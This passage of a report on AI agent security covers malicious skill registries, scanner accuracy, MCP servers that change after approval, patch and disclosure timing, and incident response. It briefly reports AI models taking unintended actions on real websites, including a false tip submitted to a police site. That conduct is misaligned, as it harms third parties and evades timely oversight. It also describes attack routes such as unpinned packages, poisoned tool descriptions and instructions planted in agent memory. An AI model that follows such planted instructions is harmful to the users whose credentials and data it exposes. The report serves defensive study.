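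Checking a skill only at installation can also miss malicious code that arrives later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by the company SafeDep, in which a harmless skill relied on an outside package without pinning its version. An attacker could later publish a malicious version of that package, and the skill would run it without any change to its own files. Pinning the package version would have prevented this with little effort.

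### How well scanners find malicious skills

ClawHub did not at first require review of submitted skills. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, in its first audit, and Li and colleagues report that the number of malicious skills later reached 1,184. ClawHub and other registries now scan many of their skills, and three studies have compared the results.

| Study | Skills covered by every scanner | Flagged by at least one | Flagged by all |
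|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues, Skills.sh, five scanners | 27,111 | 31% | 0.12% |
| Koc and colleagues, ClawHub, three scanners | 67,453 | 53% | 0.69% |
| Xiong and Zhang, ClawHub, three scanners | 61,990 | 39% | 0.72% |

The first row comes from *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026), the second from *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026), and the third from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). The second row's total includes a small share of skills for which a scanner returned no usable result.

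The scanners look for different things, so low agreement doesn't show that they are all wrong. VirusTotal runs files through about 70 antivirus engines, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines instructions for excessive permissions and similar risks. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. This comparison is partly circular because ClawHub's automated reviewer sees the scanners' results before it decides. In addition, Koc and most of the other authors work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA.

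Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with two human reviewers, who examined 180 skills without seeing the scan results and agreed on which ones needed a closer look. The scanner based on a language model flagged 61% of these, VirusTotal 25% and pattern matching 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. These figures come from a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so they may not represent the registry. The reviewers also did not limit their flags to malicious skills.

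Yang and colleagues ran a larger test on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. The best combination missed 7% of the malicious skills and blocked 6% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner blocked no harmless skills but caught only 7% of the malicious ones. Rule-based scanners missed skills most often because their rules didn't cover the method of attack. Instructions in plain language were another common cause. Two rule-based scanners caught 8% and 12% of a set of malicious skills written in natural language. Adding a language model raised those rates to 97% and 65%.

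Even the best scanner in that test would raise mostly false alarms if run on a whole registry. If 1% of 65,000 skills were malicious, it would catch about 605 of them and block about 4,050 harmless ones, so only about one alert in eight would be right. Real performance could be worse, because scanners generally scored lower on skills collected from registries than on skills researchers wrote for testing.

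Holzbauer and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by checking whether each flagged skill made sense in the GitHub project it came from. They considered only 15 of 2,887 flagged cases (0.5%) still suspicious. This suggests that many alarms are false, but 0.5% probably underestimates the share of flagged cases that are malicious, because the 15 include only skills that matched their project when the project itself looked suspicious. A malicious skill added to an innocent project would not count. Human reviewers found all 18 sampled projects harmless, which is still consistent with up to about 15% being malicious.

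### What the registries have changed

By the end of May 2026, ClawHub was scanning skills before listing them. An automated reviewer combined the scanners' results, and each skill had a summary card, but signing was still only a proposal. Yang and colleagues report that ClawHub has also adopted Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, and that Skills.sh uses three outside scanners. They list no scanner for SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files.

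More warnings don't necessarily help users choose skills. SkillSpector recommended against installing 46% of the ClawHub skills in Yang and colleagues' sample, and users may well ignore such a common warning, just as they ignore constant approval requests. They can't rely on community feedback instead, since 78% of skills had no stars or comments in June.

Some weaknesses come from how registries distribute skills rather than from the skills' content. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory link to GitHub projects instead of keeping their own copies. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects, used by 121 skills, whose account names an attacker could have registered to supply new files. They reserved those names to prevent this and advised both registries to distribute the files themselves, as ClawHub does.

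ClawHub has also become harder for outsiders to check. Xiong and Zhang lost access to its public archive of skill files during their study, and the site stopped serving the text of users' comments.

### Tool servers that change after approval

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting tools to models, in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a database search. The server's tool descriptions go into the model's prompt, so a server can harm users through those descriptions as well as through its code.

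*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 41% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. About nine in ten of those servers had rewritten a description, which is usually harmless. More seriously, 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so users can't look up how a tool's instructions have changed.

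An automated scan flagged 11.1% of 14,353 servers for a high-severity weakness. Kraishan checked a sample of the findings by hand and only 56% were correct, which lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. Most of these cases were servers open to the network without proper access control. The scan found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, though it could detect only blatant ones. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 in six registries, and 18 with suspicious descriptions.

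Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers on the public internet and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. About 92% of the servers did not use OAuth, a common standard for authorising access. Some of these may use another method or offer only public data, so the 92% figure does not measure how many are open to abuse.

Pinning works for servers that users install as packages, but not for servers that run on someone else's computer. For the second kind, Kraishan recommends that the user's software remember the approved host and warn if it changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) suggests rechecking a server as soon as the hash of its description changes. This came to about 39 checks a day for a registry of 19,000 servers, which is manageable. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often would have caught about 20% of the known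 servers whose descriptions changed later.

Bharti's data cover the short description in the registry, not the tool descriptions that the model reads. An agent framework should therefore store a hash of each tool description when the owner approves it, and ask for approval again if the text changes. A server can still change its behaviour without changing the description, so tools still need to be isolated.

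Hosted models pose the same problem, since a provider can change one without changing its name. A team can pin a downloaded model by its hash, but with a hosted model it can only request a version and trust the provider. Changing models can also affect a scanner that relies on one. On one set of skills from public registries, AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 score of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. Before a registry switches its scanner's model, it should test the scanner with the new model on skills already known to be malicious.

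## Does fast response after release reduce harm?

Hardly any evidence links faster fixes to fewer attacks, although vendors who face a public deadline usually meet it. Outsiders find some flaws that got past every check before release. The vendor receives a report (intake), decides whether the flaw is real and serious (triage), writes a fix, and publishes it with an advisory. Users are protected only once they install the fix. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in one agent framework within a day of its disclosure, and some agent failures can't be fixed with a patch.

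### Where the time goes

Kholoosi and colleagues found that studies of practitioners cover finding and fixing flaws much better than triaging and disclosing them. Most vendors also don't publish the dates of each step. Open-source browsers are an exception, because anyone can see when a fix enters the code. Schoen (2022) used those dates to measure how long it took to handle 75 flaws reported by Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software.

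| Browser or engine | Flaws | Days from report to public fix | Days from public fix to release | Share of the wait after the fix was public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 82% |
| WebKit (Apple) | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 84% |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 56% |

The first step, writing the fix, took less time than the second, shipping it. Until the fix ships, an attacker can read the repaired code and work out the flaw while every user is still vulnerable. Firefox's developers deliberately hold back security fixes to shorten this period, which partly explains why their first step is slower. Open-source agent frameworks have the same problem whenever a fix sits in the public repository before the next release.

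The delay continues after a vendor releases a fix, because the fix often passes to another vendor before a user can install it (Willis, 2025). Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* tries to track this delay by recording the first date on which a user's device was protected. By 3 November 2026, it listed 57 closed reports for the year, and the protection date was unknown for 46 of them.

### Do public deadlines speed up fixes?

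The usual argument for disclosure is that vendors patch a flaw faster once it is public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using data from the CERT centre and SecurityFocus, a security information site. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors responded faster than others.

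*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016) reanalyzes data from the same researchers on flaws from 2001 to 2003, and its results make that estimate look less secure. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws waited longer for a patch than privately reported ones. The post suggests that people report the worst flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concludes that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch.

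The post's own figures seem to point the other way. Its model estimates the chance that a patch arrives on a given day, so a multiplier above 1 means a faster patch. The multipliers for severe flaws and open-source software are above 1, which agrees with Arora and colleagues. The average multiplier for private reports is 1.35, so if the post labels its variables correctly, private reports got patches sooner. For a flaw of average severity, the multiplier for private reports fell from about 2.8 in 2001 to 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003. Only the 2003 figure supports the case for disclosure, and the model explains little of the variation. The estimated effect of disclosure in this period therefore depends heavily on the model, and the data are more than 20 years old.

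Project Zero's deadline is a more direct test. The team gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, with 14 more if a fix is nearly ready, and then publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. According to Google Project Zero (2019), a policy page that the team updated in July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. For more than a decade before adopting the deadline, the researchers had let vendors set the schedule, and many fixes took over six months or never came.

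That is a large improvement, but the comparison with the earlier period rests on the team's recollection, without published figures. Schoen also warns that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as special because they know the team will publish. Vendors could be meeting the deadline by delaying other people's reports. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

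The later trend is weaker than it looks. The average time to fix fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. Schoen lists Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux separately, and if each had kept its 2019 share of the reports, the average for those four would have fallen only from 68 days to about 62. About two-thirds of the overall improvement came from the remaining vendors, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. That group included dozens of projects, and Schoen notes that the team may have picked different targets.

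Vendors have not become much faster since. The 57 reports closed in 2026 took a median of 42 days and an average of 48. Those figures exclude reports that were still open, including six past their deadline, five of which concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

### Does publishing flaws help attackers?

Critics of disclosure argue that it helps criminals find flaws. Some also object to searching for flaws at all, because even a patch reveals the flaw it repairs. If attackers would never have found the flaw on their own, fixing it could do more harm than good.

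The objection depends on how often two people find the same flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) measured this with thousands of reports to Chromium and Firefox. In versions that ordinary users run, a second person independently reported 8.6% of Chromium's flaws and 9.3% of Firefox's. Attackers don't file reports, so the share that somebody else found is probably higher. These rates are high enough to make leaving flaws alone a bad policy for software with many users, but they don't show that patching every flaw is urgent.

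Publishing a flaw before it is fixed is harder to defend than publishing it afterward. Project Zero argues that its reports usually describe only one of several flaws an attacker would need to combine, so turning a report into a working attack takes skill and money, and anyone with both could find another flaw. The team also says that withholding details after a fix achieves little, because attackers study the patches. On its policy page, it reports no substantial difference in opportunistic attacks between flaws it published at the deadline and flaws it published after a fix. That comparison is useful, but the team was judging its own policy, and few flaws miss the deadline.

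The reply also applies better to browsers and phones than to agent frameworks. Project Zero itself says that opportunistic attackers prefer published flaws that need little further work, such as design and logic errors, and many flaws in agent frameworks are of this kind. AI also makes it easier to turn a description into an attack. A sensible policy for frameworks is to keep the deadline, because vendors respond to it, but to hold back working attack code until users have had time to update.

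### What bug bounties buy

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for flaws in two browsers.

| Browser | Total paid | Bounties | Average bounty | Share of patched flaws found through the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $580,000 | 501 | about $1,160 | 28% |
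| Firefox | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 | 24% |

Finifter and colleagues judged both programs good value compared with hiring full-time researchers. But the vendor also has to pay staff to read every report, and outsiders might have reported some of these flaws for free.

Larger rewards seem to attract better reports. In July 2024 Google raised its top payments by up to 200%. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that the number of flaws reported rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, over the next six months. They found no definitive evidence that the higher rewards caused this total to rise. The increase in high-value flaws was clearer, and it came both from established researchers and from a few very productive newcomers. Some of those newcomers may have left other companies' programs, so part of Google's gain could be a loss for those programs.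 Most of the study's researchers worked at Google.

A bounty reduces harm only if hunters find the flaws that attackers would have used. Atefi and colleagues found that outside hunters and the vendor's own staff report different types of flaw, which is a good reason to have both. But attackers exploited flaws that differed from both groups' findings, so some of the bounty money pays for flaws that attackers were unlikely to use.

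AI has since moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to reading reports. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how the share of valid reports at curl, a data-transfer tool used by billions of devices, fell from its long-time level of about 15% to 5% in 2025, while the number of reports reached a record. The project stopped paying bounties in early 2026, but the number of reports did not fall. Report quality later rose so much that the maintainers were spending hours each day on good ones.

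Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for many companies, received more than four times as many submissions during three weeks in March 2026, and most were wrong or poor (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty because flaws were arriving faster than projects could fix them (Privacy Guides, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026). *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) notes that Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source program on 1 October. The paper's analysis of 120,918 bug reports in 101 projects also found that reports of AI-discovered bugs got less follow-up.

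Google still pays bug bounties, including a record $17.1 million in 2025, and expected to pay more in 2026, though less for some individual flaws (SecurityWeek, 2026). A small framework project probably can't handle as many reports as a program that size attracts. It would do better to spend its money on people to triage reports and fix flaws than on attracting more submissions.

### Twenty hours to the first attack

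Langflow is an open-source framework for building agents, with more than 145,000 stars on GitHub. A flaw disclosed on 17 March 2026 let anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in. The security company Sysdig, which was running decoy servers to watch for attacks, recorded the first attempt within 20 hours of the disclosure and the first theft of sensitive data just under 25 hours after it, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026). The decoys show when attackers began, but not how many real servers they broke into.

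Even a prompt patch does little if users install it on an ordinary maintenance schedule. The table below assumes that a fix is available at disclosure and that each installation checks for updates at regular intervals, starting at a random time. It shows how many installations would have the fix if the first attack came 20 hours after disclosure.

| Interval between updates | Updated before the first attack |
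|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% |
| 1 day | 83% |
| 1 week | 12% |
| 30 days | 3% |

Real installations do worse because some never update, as the Heartbleed scan showed. Framework developers could help by releasing security fixes separately from new features. Users could then install the fixes automatically, with less risk that an update changes how their agents behave.

Organisations that patch only after a flaw enters the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities will be late for some attacks. *30 Days of Agent CVEs* (Callahan, 2026) describes another Langflow flaw, which let one logged-in user run another user's workflow. Sysdig saw attacks on it from 25 June, 12 days before CISA added it to the catalogue on 7 July. Callahan calls this the catalogue's first entry for an agent platform, but CISA had listed an earlier Langflow flaw in May 2025. CISA warned in a June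 directive that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw.

PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, went through a similar race in October 2026. Its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, word leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

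Fast response may have prevented harm in this case, but we can't tell how much. The restrictions on access may have helped as much as the patch, and the flaws may have been hard to exploit on a large scale. Five days is also a short time to detect break-ins. Still, restricting access has a clear advantage over patching because a site's owner can do it before a fix exists.

### OpenClaw's response to 470 advisories

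OpenClaw had no security response team when it became popular in January and February 2026, according to Li and colleagues. The project grew from one contributor to more than 1,800 by late April. Its founder joined OpenAI in February, and the project then announced a foundation to look after it. Suwansathit and colleagues write that the second wave of advisories arrived while developers were still merging patches for the first. They say the disclosure process was more mature by March and April.

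The developers fixed many flaws within days. But no provider installs OpenClaw's updates, so owners had to install the fixes themselves, and OpenClaw appeals to people who don't program. Advisories averaged more than six a day over 75 days. Someone who installed OpenClaw at the end of February and never updated it would have missed the fixes for up to 247 advisories by mid-April.

Security tools may not have warned the owners who relied on them. Li and colleagues found that public trackers listed more than 100 advisories and more than ten CVE identifiers for OpenClaw by April, far fewer than the 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues collected. If the CVE count is nearly complete, a scanner that matches CVE identifiers would have missed most of the flaws.

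None of these figures shows how many installations stayed vulnerable. The most useful measurement would be to regularly scan for OpenClaw gateways reachable from the public internet and record each one's version. Comparing the results with the dates of the fixes would show how many owners updated and how quickly. Without that comparison, a large number of published fixes is evidence of the developers' work but doesn't show that users were protected.

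### When there is nothing to patch

A patch closes the route an attacker used, but it doesn't undo the attack. In the June attacks, intruders combined two Langflow flaws to collect cloud credentials and the keys that customers use to pay for language models. Those keys would still have worked after the owner updated Langflow. Updating also doesn't remove any instructions the attacker left in the agent's saved memory or conversation history.

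If a model follows instructions in an attacker's email or takes a harmful action on its own, there may be no faulty code to fix. In that case, the team has to limit what the agent can do while they investigate.

| Measure | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw credentials | Stops further use of stolen keys | Data that the attacker has already copied |
| Disable a tool | Stops the action that caused the harm | Other tools that can have the same effect |
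| Clear or restore saved memory | Removes planted instructions | The email or web page they came from |
| Change the model | May stop the behaviour | Different weaknesses, which need new tests |
| Examine the logs | Shows what happened and who was affected | The harm itself |

Withdrawing credentials should come first in a response because it works even if the team has misunderstood the attack. It is quick only if each agent has its own credentials, because cancelling a key that ten agents share stops all ten. Changing the model should come last because the team has to test the replacement before using it.

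Logging has to be set up before an incident happens. A list of tool calls doesn't show which text caused them, so a team reconstructing the incident also needs the full prompt with the source of each part, the exact model version, the inputs to each call, any approval, and the credential the agent used. These records will contain private emails and possibly passwords, so they need protection too. The argument for all these measures is based on how the attacks work, because nobody has compared organisations that prepared this way with organisations that didn't.

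Unintended model behaviour can take much longer to detect than a break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one July case, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If an attacker took over an agent, a similar delay could let them use stolen keys for weeks before anyone withdrew them.

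### What EU law now requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Manufacturers must report these by legal deadlines to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also tell affected users.

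| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The reporting duty covers products that were already on the EU market, wherever their makers are based. Most of the Act's other requirements, such as secure default settings and handling vulnerabilities throughout a support period, apply from December 2027.

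The Act covers agent frameworks unevenly. A company that sells a framework in the EU has to report. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is outside the Act, but a foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use has lighter duties. It has to report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development, and it can't be fined. OpenClaw's foundation might fall into this group. A purely online service is generally outside the Act unless it performs remote processing that a covered product needs to work.

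The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and does not require that the weakness be fixable by a code change. A prompt injection that criminals are using could therefore qualify, although authorities and courts will have to settle that. If a model causes harm without an attacker, the maker would have to report the harm only if it amounts to a severe incident.

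The reporting duty is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. It also can't guarantee that a warning arrives in time, because the 24 hours begin only when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation. In the Langflow case, the first exploitation attempt came within 20 hours of disclosure and the first theft of data about five hours later, so a manufacturer could meet the deadline and still report after the data was stolen.
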